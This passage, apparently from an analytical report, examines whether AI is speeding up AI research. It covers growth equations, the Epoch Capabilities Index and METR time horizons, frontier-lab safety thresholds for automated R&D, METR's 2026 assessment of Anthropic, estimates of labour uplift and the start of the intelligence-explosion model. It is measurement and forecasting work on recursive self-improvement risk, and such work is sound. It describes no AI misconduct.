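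MacAskill and Moorhouse had already tried a version of this objection, which they credit to Trammell, in a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Leaving aside that ideas get harder to find, every tenfold rise in effort multiplies the pace of progress by 5.6 in the standard equation, but only adds about 1.7 times today's pace in the alternative. A ten-million-fold rise in effort then makes progress about 13 times as fast, instead of about 180,000 times. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear", especially once they account for ideas getting harder to find.

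The concession should be more prominent than a footnote, because progress reaches 13 times today's pace only at the end of the decade. If effort grows fivefold a year, progress averages about seven times today's pace over the ten years, which adds up to 70 years' worth. Fitting a full century of progress into the decade would require effort to grow about 11-fold a year, which is between the 8-fold and 14-fold estimates from the 2026 data. This calculation still assumes that ideas don't get any harder to find. Two equations can therefore give the same result for adding a few researchers today but completely different results for having ten million times as many.

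Trammell proposes an experiment that could help choose between them. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. If 10,000 agents made little more progress than 1,000, they would have reached the limit of their tools. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly that limit can rise.

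## Measuring whether AI progress has sped up

The growth rates in the last section describe the work that goes into research. Forecasters also have to measure the output, which for AI is how quickly new models improve on old ones. Researchers usually plot each model's ability against its date and fit a straight line, whose slope is the pace of progress. If later models follow a steeper line than earlier ones, progress has accelerated. The result depends heavily on the scale used for ability, which has no natural unit.

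### Two scales of ability

A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI, has a short useful life. The first models to try it score close to zero, and a few years later the best ones score close to the maximum. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, joins many benchmarks into one longer scale. It assumes that each model has an ability C and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness s, which together give the model's expected score:

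score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A program searches for the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores at once. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no tests in common, but they can still be compared through models released in between, which took some of the same tests as each of them.

Epoch AI set the scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. A score is meaningful only relative to other scores, but a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, so the scores can be used to check whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI found that the best models improved by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The speedup roughly coincided with the introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem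 at length before answering, and with developers' greater reliance on reinforcement learning.

METR's time horizon measures AI ability in human working time. METR has people and AI systems attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the people take. It then fits a curve for how an AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The AI's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An AI with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The AI itself may need only minutes, and it may fail at much shorter tasks of a different kind.

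METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about threefold a year. METR added longer tasks in early 2026, and *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year. The post predicted that the pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of developers' computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year.

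The two scales show fairly similar rates of progress. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At that ratio, 8 points a year would double the horizon every seven and a half months, and 15 points a year every four months, close to METR's figures.

The same conversion shows how easily people can misread "twice as fast". Doubling the pace from 15 to 30 ECI points a year means six doublings of the time horizon a year instead of three, so the horizon would grow 64-fold a year instead of eightfold. If growth rose only from eightfold to sixteenfold a year, that would be four doublings instead of three, which is a third faster, though a reader might call it twice the pace. And if the horizon keeps growing eightfold every year, a graph of it in hours will curve sharply upwards even though the pace on the ECI has not changed.

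### Why both scales are wearing out

Scores near the maximum carry little information in the ECI formula. The step from 98% to 99% represents the same gain in ability as the step from 50% to 67%, so a few badly written questions can hide a large improvement. Developers can also make their models look more capable than they are by tuning them to popular benchmarks. New benchmarks help for a while, but each one has to overlap with the old ones before it can be placed on the scale.

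Longer tasks also make the time horizon harder to measure, because timing several experts on a month-long task costs much more than timing people on an hour-long one, and some experts will give up. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler notes that METR had averaged only the successful human attempts and had used rough estimates for tasks that no person completed. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

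The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts by that factor and the slope stays the same. The slope would change only if the error grew with the length of the task, for instance because METR had recruited better people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

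The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a more basic problem. He recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the time a task takes people doubles. Tasks hardly got harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold rises. A model series that improved at a constant rate would pass quickly through the range from 3 to 30 minutes and then appear to slow down.

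Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. They concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and also getting harder to measure. They had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that the exponential trend continued for some abilities, but the models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

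These results limit what either scale can show about an intelligence explosion. Computers can grade programming problems, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI similarly warned that the 2024 acceleration may not have extended to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. The claim that "AI progress has doubled" is therefore best read as applying only to tasks with checkable answers.

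### What would count as a dramatic speed-up

Some AI companies have written an acceleration threshold into their safety policies. Anthropic's is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's precautions to what its models can do. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July 2026. Two conditions must hold:

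1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating that research, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The threshold for a speed-up depends heavily on which period a forecaster uses to set the "fastest sustained rate." On the public ECI, using the years before April 2024 gives a threshold of only 16 points a year, which progress since 2024 has nearly matched. Using the faster period that followed raises the threshold to 30. The later baseline fits the policy better, provided that AI was still contributing little to research at that time.

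The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a much higher bar for its "critical" level of AI self-improvement. AI would reach it by producing a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. A research agent better than human scientists would also meet the bar. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 referred to AI substantially accelerating AI progress from historical rates, but gave no number. It had a separate level for AI that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost.

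METR (2025) used a stricter duration in a forecasting study. Its question required a year's worth of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, every four months for two years. METR measured progress in effective compute and assumed that a team had about three months to adapt the older algorithms to more computation.

| Threshold | Pace | Compared with | How long | Must AI be the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
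| Anthropic, July 2026 | 2 times | Fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much | Not specified | Plausibly |
| METR's forecasting question, 2025 | 3 times | 2018 to 2024 | Two years | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 5 times | 2024 | Several months | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates | Not specified | Yes |

A company could meet Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's. The companies also revise the documents that set these thresholds, so forecasters should specify which company and version they mean.

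### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic's data for eleven weeks, ending on 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. They saw scores for unreleased models but, according to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), neither asked for nor received access to test those models.

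Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. News reports often shortened this. Chan and Huamani (2026) wrote in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which leaves out most of the nineteen-month baseline.

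The public evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to Epoch AI's public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable. To test for acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, then divides the later slope by the earlier one.

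Using this method, METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's account and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) give the same figures.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, though this was a subjective guess. EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence on the point and that Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. METR also found that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs of such contributions.

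Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster. METR could still list the kinds of evidence it had seen, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It also said much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it might not have settled the disagreement.

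Bot Mutiny also reports that, partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, and that one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Neither complication gives a strong reason to doubt the estimate of pace. A larger concern is that METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead to it losing access in future.

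### How much the answer depends on the fit

According to Brinsa, the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty about which models belong in the graph and how the scale works, and other reasonable choices about these give different answers.

| Choice | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
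| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | About 1.7 |
| A one-time jump at Claude Mythos, followed by a new slope | 1.63 |
| The same, with the new slope starting ten weeks later | 1.69 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's alternative analysis choices, including other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |

Suppose a company's models improve by 15 points every year, but one unusually good model adds a one-time jump of 8 points. Scores rise by 23 points that year, so a straight line from the start of the year to the end is about 1.5 times as steep as before, even though the underlying pace has not changed. The jump could be mistaken for a speedup until the next year, when scores would again rise by only 15 points.

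This question is still open because Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the models before it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and no other change. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because their scores continue along the steeper line. Their scores also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Brinsa similarly reports that the newer internal models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump.

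The two fits with a jump come from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post for which dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways. Even with a jump at Mythos, the later models improved more than 1.6 times as fast as the earlier ones. The author guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently. The data are too sparse to confirm that, because splitting a handful of models into three periods leaves very few in each.

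dprkay also suspects that indices of this kind may favour straight lines. People write new benchmarks in response to the latest models, and developers train their models in response to the latest benchmarks. A real acceleration could therefore look smoother than it was.

The choice of models matters more. When METR included models from developers other than Anthropic, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. If the first is right, part of the 1.9 results from measuring against a starting figure that was too low. If the second is right, the estimate that includes other developers is a poor guide to Anthropic's own progress.

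The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed a third explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. In this account, the public ECI accelerated in 2024 because OpenAI, whose models then led the field, sped up. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each acceleration therefore happened at one company rather than across the industry. Most people attribute OpenAI's acceleration to reasoning models, and AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain it. Anthropic might have got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later.

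Public scores give this some support. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the ECI, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and close behind the two leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. A gain of 16 points in fourteen months is about 14 a year. If the best public models had improved by 30 points a year, they would have scored about 185. So although Anthropic sped up, the pace of progress at the public frontier probably did not double over that period. The result might differ for unreleased models, and comparing two scores is a crude measure.

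nostalgebraist's explanation fits the timing of the break better than it fits METR's view of what has sustained the pace since then. METR already allowed that other factors were important in late 2025. Its case that AI now accounts for most of the speed-up rests largely on the hidden evidence, so outsiders cannot say how well it answers the objection.

The widest range in the table, 1.1 to 2.9, comes partly from the difficulty scale. Benchmark scores show which tasks are harder than others, but how much harder depends on an assumption about how difficulty is distributed. If the gap in difficulty between the older tasks and the hardest new ones is larger than METR's main analysis assumes, recent models have improved more and the acceleration is larger. If the gap is smaller, much of the acceleration disappears. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally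 well, so more scores of the same kind might not show which is right.

Nearly all of these estimates are well above 1, so some acceleration at Anthropic is likely. An acceleration of at least 2, the number in the company's policy, is much less certain.

### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

METR had already criticized Anthropic's evidence on this subject in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). In that report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report did not support it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

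In its next risk report, released in August, Anthropic said that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company still rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, notes that the company was less sure than before because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

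METR read a private version that was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it "plausible" that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

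In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, judged from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra also inferred that AI was speeding up individual researchers far more than twofold.

Part of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. METR's main estimate compares Anthropic's present pace with its past pace, while the August statement compared the present pace with what it would have been without AI. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would now be 1.2. AI would then be making progress 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. The pace would have doubled even though AI's contribution was still "not yet a factor of 2". Anthropic's first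 condition uses the comparison with the past, and its second requires only that AI is a plausible cause.

Even so, the first condition refers to overall capabilities, and METR measured well-specified tasks. If progress on tasks that need judgement has sped up less, the overall figure is below 2. The figure could also be lower if Anthropic was unusually slow during the baseline period before late 2025, which METR considered possible. But the policy also counts a speed-up that the company only expects, so Anthropic does not need to wait for a clear measurement. An outside team with unusual access did not say until November that the company had plausibly crossed the line by July. Cotra's reading is reasonable given the policy's wording, but the crossing is not an established fact.

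### Perplexity as a yardstick

A forecaster could avoid benchmarks altogether by using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The calculation takes the probabilities that it gave to the ones that actually came next and averages their logarithms:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

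If a language model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/8 every time, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. If that probability rises to 1/4, its perplexity falls to 4. Measuring perplexity requires no human graders or new tasks. Perplexity also changes smoothly as models improve, whereas a benchmark score may stay near zero for years and then rise suddenly.

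But gains from the later stages of training don't always show up in perplexity. The largest known change in the pace of progress came with reasoning models. Developers achieved much of that gain by rewarding models for solving problems, which doesn't necessarily make them better at predicting ordinary text. A forecaster who tracked only perplexity in 2024 could have missed much of the acceleration that Epoch AI found.

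Perplexity could still help track the first stage of training, where developers have long used prediction error to compare methods. To measure the speed of AI progress as a whole, researchers would also need a measure of what finished models can do, and every such measure now has the problems that METR found at Anthropic.

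## Tracing a speed-up to AI's own work

A graph can show that model ability is improving faster, but not why. METR's view that AI caused most of Anthropic's roughly twofold speed-up rests largely on evidence that the company removed, so outsiders have to rely on published figures on how much AI does inside the companies. Many of those figures are far larger than two, but none measures how many times faster AI capabilities advance than they would without AI's help (the progress multiplier).

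Forecasters can estimate a progress multiplier from the published figures in two steps. They first use the figures as clues to labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. They then use a model of how research works to convert labour uplift into a progress multiplier.

### Five indicators of automation

From least to most direct, the usual indicators are:

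1. the share of code that AI writes
2. the share of research work that AI completes with only high-level supervision
3. researchers' own estimates of how much more they achieve with AI
4. time savings that analysts estimate from transcripts of people working with AI
5. controlled trials, in which people do some tasks with AI and others without it

At Anthropic, Claude's share of merged code rose from the low single digits to more than 80% in about 16 months. That share does not measure how much more productive the engineers became. Suppose a team used to write 100 lines a day by hand, and AI now writes those lines plus 900 lines of minor tools. AI's share of the code is now 100%, but the team has gained only the time it used to spend typing and whatever the minor tools are worth. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives this reason for guessing that engineers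 whose code was 90% AI-written would be less than twice as productive.

The second indicator covers whole pieces of research. At Anthropic, AI completed 26% of them in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. If that work would have taken 26% of people's time, and they did the rest at their old speed, total output would be about 1.35 times as high (1 ÷ 0.74). The true uplift could be higher, because AI also helps with the other 74%, or lower, if AI took on tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, so the steep rise is more informative than the level.

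OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar change. Until June, the company's AI agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, though the company's computing power had also grown.

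An agent-day isn't equivalent to a researcher's day. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI concluded that agents were meaningfully speeding up research, but that overall progress would probably rise more slowly than these measures.

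### Asking people and timing them

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, how much AI had changed the value of their work. It asked this in three ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The median answer to a separate question about speed was 3 times. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for things that would have taken a long time by hand but matter little, such as an interactive dashboard for a project's data. On one of the value questions, the median estimates were 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times.

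METR gave several reasons to doubt even the lower answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so the sample may be unrepresentative. Its own staff, who knew of its earlier findings on overestimation, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also reviewed seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

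In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which the company thought was somewhat too high. METR had already recommended that Anthropic use larger samples, different framing and finer answer options in its surveys. After running its own survey, METR also suggested asking managers, who may judge the value of people's work more objectively than those people can.

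Estimates based on transcripts rely less on memory. METR analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven of its staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same successful work, and METR divided that by the time the staff had spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 for one person to 13 for another, who usually had more than two agents running at once.

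The study treats these numbers as soft upper bounds on uplift. Without AI, the staff member responsible would not have made about half of the code changes in a sample of eight. The transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. If someone spends four hours coding at four times the old speed and four hours in meetings, the day's output is (4 × 4 + 4) ÷ 8, or 2.5 times the old amount.

Time savings and value can differ widely. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic says the work would not have been done otherwise, so it didn't put the company four years ahead.

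Controlled trials avoid most of these problems because they compare work done with and without AI. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, recounts that open-source developers in its early 2025 trial believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. The models are now far better, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's uplift, but the developers' misjudgment is a good reason not to trust self-reports. Repeating the trial has become difficult because many developers no longer want to work without AI. The original design also had people work on one issue at a time, which would miss any gain from running several agents at once.

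### From faster progress back to faster researchers

Cotra reasons in the opposite direction, starting from the claim that AI has doubled the pace of progress and asking how large labour uplift would have to be for that to be true.

Progress in effective compute comes partly from using more computing power in training and partly from better software. Suppose each supplies half, so a pace of 10 units a year is 5 from computing power and 5 from software. If growth in computing power doesn't speed up, doubling the pace to 20 requires 15 units from software, three times as much as before. If software instead supplies two-thirds, a pace of 9 units is 3 from computing power and 6 from software. Doubling that to 18 again requires 15 from software, but this is only 2.5 times as much as before.

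Better software in turn requires both researchers and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experiments. With the same experiments, labour must rise ninefold for software to advance three times as fast, and 6.25-fold for it to advance 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range for software to between two and three times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Squaring those figures gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times.

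The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The company keeps hiring at about its old rate, so AI's contribution must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Suppose that at the old pace the labour needed rose 50% a year, hiring exactly met that need, and experiments stayed fixed. After six months at the faster pace, the required uplift would have grown from 6.25 to about 8.5 if software advanced 2.5 times as fast, and from 9 to 13.5 if it advanced three times as fast. Cotra's rough estimate of the required uplift is 10.

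Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. That gives each researcher more than the output of a team of ten, since ten people duplicate work and have to coordinate. Anthropic probably could not have matched this speed-up by hiring any number of people.

According to Cotra, Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models. This is surprisingly close to 10, but it is only modest support for a tenfold uplift. If the staff meant speed, and speed exaggerates value as much as it did in METR's survey, 12 would shrink to between about 6 and 8. The required uplift is also lower if AI caused only part of the acceleration. If AI caused 80% of it, as METR guesses, AI multiplies progress by about 1.7, and the first two steps then require an uplift of only about 4 to 5.5. These figures all suggest that researchers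 have sped up by much more than overall progress has, but they don't establish a tenfold uplift.

Much depends on how important labour is compared with experiments. A more general version of the model is:

pace of software progress = labour^w × experiments^(1 − w)

Here w is the weight of labour (0.5 in Cotra's version). The table gives the uplift needed to double overall progress if experiments don't increase. It doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

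| Weight of labour (w) | Software supplies two-thirds of progress | Software supplies half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.55 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 9.9 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 39 |

Published conversions cover most of this range. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026) guesses that an uplift of about 5 would double overall progress, and estimates that the AI Futures Project's model implies about 8. Anthropic had said that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood Research takes this to mean an uplift of about 40, and doubts that so much is needed. In the model used here, an uplift of 40 would double progress if labour had a weight of only about 0.3 and software supplied half of progress.

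### When AI speeds up only part of the job

Kwa estimates labour uplift from what researchers produce. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of their time and that AI sped up nothing else. In the simplest model, research output is the square root of the product of code and everything else. Since only code increased, labour uplift is √8, or about 2.8.

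The limit can be stricter if research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding could then only double what researchers finish, as in the earlier example of AI taking over all the coding, and they would need only twice as much code.

Kwa argues that the eightfold rise rules this out, because sensible researchers would not produce code they could not use. More moderate assumptions give similar estimates of uplift. If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast while coding's share of the day fell to 17%, which gives an uplift of 2.75. If extra code is a good substitute, coding is only 4.8 times as fast but takes up 83% of the day, which gives an uplift of 2.91.

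The calculation is more sensitive to doubts about the code itself. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is padded by 1.83 times, Kwa's rough central figure, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold. Allowing also for AI helping more with low-stakes code gives an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. If most of the extra code is barely useful, the strict limit could still hold, with researchers producing eight times as much code but finishing at most twice as much research. Kwa's best guess is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, but others at METR disagree.

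People are left mostly with judgement and checking. Anthropic found that human code review had become a bottleneck as the volume of code grew. It also tested Claude on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A second copy of Claude, acting as judge, rated Mythos Preview's suggested next step above the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. AI could therefore help researchers avoid some wrong turns, but it was not yet ready to choose the direction by itself.

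An uplift of 2.5 can't easily explain a doubling of progress. In Cotra's model, it would make software advance about 1.6 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Either uplift rose about fourfold between the spring and October, or something besides AI labour contributed. Some of that rise is plausible, since Kwa's figure leaves out help with tasks other than coding, and the uplift staff reported tripled between March and the autumn. But people gave those answers in different settings, perhaps to different questions.

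### When labour cannot replace experiments

Cotra's square root assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If every software improvement instead takes a month of thinking followed by a month of experiments, a tenfold labour uplift cuts the thinking to three days but the experiments still take a month. Improvements then arrive about 1.8 times as often, and even instant thinking could only double the pace.

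The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 1 in Cotra's model, ½ in the two-month example, and 0 when the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. The table gives labour and experiments equal weight and keeps the number of experiments fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Software pace with a tenfold uplift | Uplift needed for 2.5 times the pace | Uplift needed for 3 times the pace |
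|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 times | 6.3 | 9 |
| ⅔ | 2.3 times | 14 | 42 |
| ½ | 1.8 times | Impossible | Impossible |
| 0 | No change, if the inputs were in balance | Impossible | Impossible |

A modest change in the elasticity therefore raises the required uplift from a level Anthropic's staff already report to one nobody could achieve. Researchers may get around part of the limit by designing more informative experiments. If they can't, and progress has still doubled, the company must have run more experiments, which takes more computing power.

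### Other causes to exclude

The most serious rival explanation for a speed-up is that companies have more chips. METR largely ruled out training compute as the cause, but companies also use chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power. His model gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45, so software advances three times as fast if both triple relative to their old trends. If computing power for experiments stayed on its old trend, the same speed-up would require a labour uplift of 7.4 instead of 3.

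On this account, AI labour explains less than half of the acceleration. The argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, so data on how it used its chips could overturn it. Forecasters could also disagree about what counts as AI's contribution. If the company bought more chips because AI had given it more experiments worth running, one forecaster could credit AI with the whole gain and another with only the part due to labour. Anyone writing a forecasting question about the cause has to specify which definition applies.

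Extra staff are a weaker explanation for the acceleration. Companies were already hiring before it began, so only hiring above the old trend could explain it. In Cotra's model, doubling the research staff beyond that trend would make software advance at most 1.4 times as fast and overall progress 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. The real effect would probably be smaller, because new people duplicate work and need training. METR could also check for unusual hiring because it had access to headcount records.

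New training methods nearly doubled the pace of progress on Epoch AI's index in 2024, even though AI was doing little research at the time. Epoch AI's April 2026 report tested how well different curves predicted data they had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Even if evidence showed that AI now does a large share of research, another speed-up could still come from a new training method, though AI might have helped discover it.

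If developers began tuning their models more heavily to benchmarks, scores would rise faster, which could also look like acceleration. Steady tuning would raise scores without necessarily changing how fast they rise. Tests written after a model's training has ended would help to expose heavier tuning, especially if their tasks don't resemble those in popular benchmarks.

A single model's results can also mislead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers several explanations for the jump at Claude Mythos. Anthropic had been behind on the capabilities index and may have just caught up. It may also have spent an unusual amount of computing power on one model. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. Either explanation would produce a burst that soon faded, so the continued gains in Anthropic's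 newer models are evidence that neither fully explains the jump.

If AI's labour is causing the speed-up, improvements should come faster still as AI assistants get better, and should be largest in the parts of research where agents do most of the work. Other causes could produce the same pattern by chance. A company could test this more directly by withholding its newest models from randomly chosen teams and comparing how much each team's work improved the next model. METR has suggested a smaller version for future surveys, in which some participants would actually lose access to AI for a month. But as AI becomes more useful, these tests sacrifice more research work.

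Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. If a company spends efficiently, those shares give a rough guide to the weight of labour. Knowing that weight would make the conversion from uplift to progress much less uncertain, since lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the uplift needed to double progress from 6–9 to 21–39.

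## Testing whether the acceleration sustains itself

A speed-up caused by AI can be temporary. Each new system may be harder to improve than the last, so progress could jump once and then slow down. The outcome depends on whether the AI research workforce grows faster than new improvements get harder to find. Economists have a standard model of this, and most forecasts of a software intelligence explosion use some version of it.

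### The standard model

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the race with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers make AI software twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18. Two researchers need three months to write 6 papers, and four need four and a half months to write 18. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

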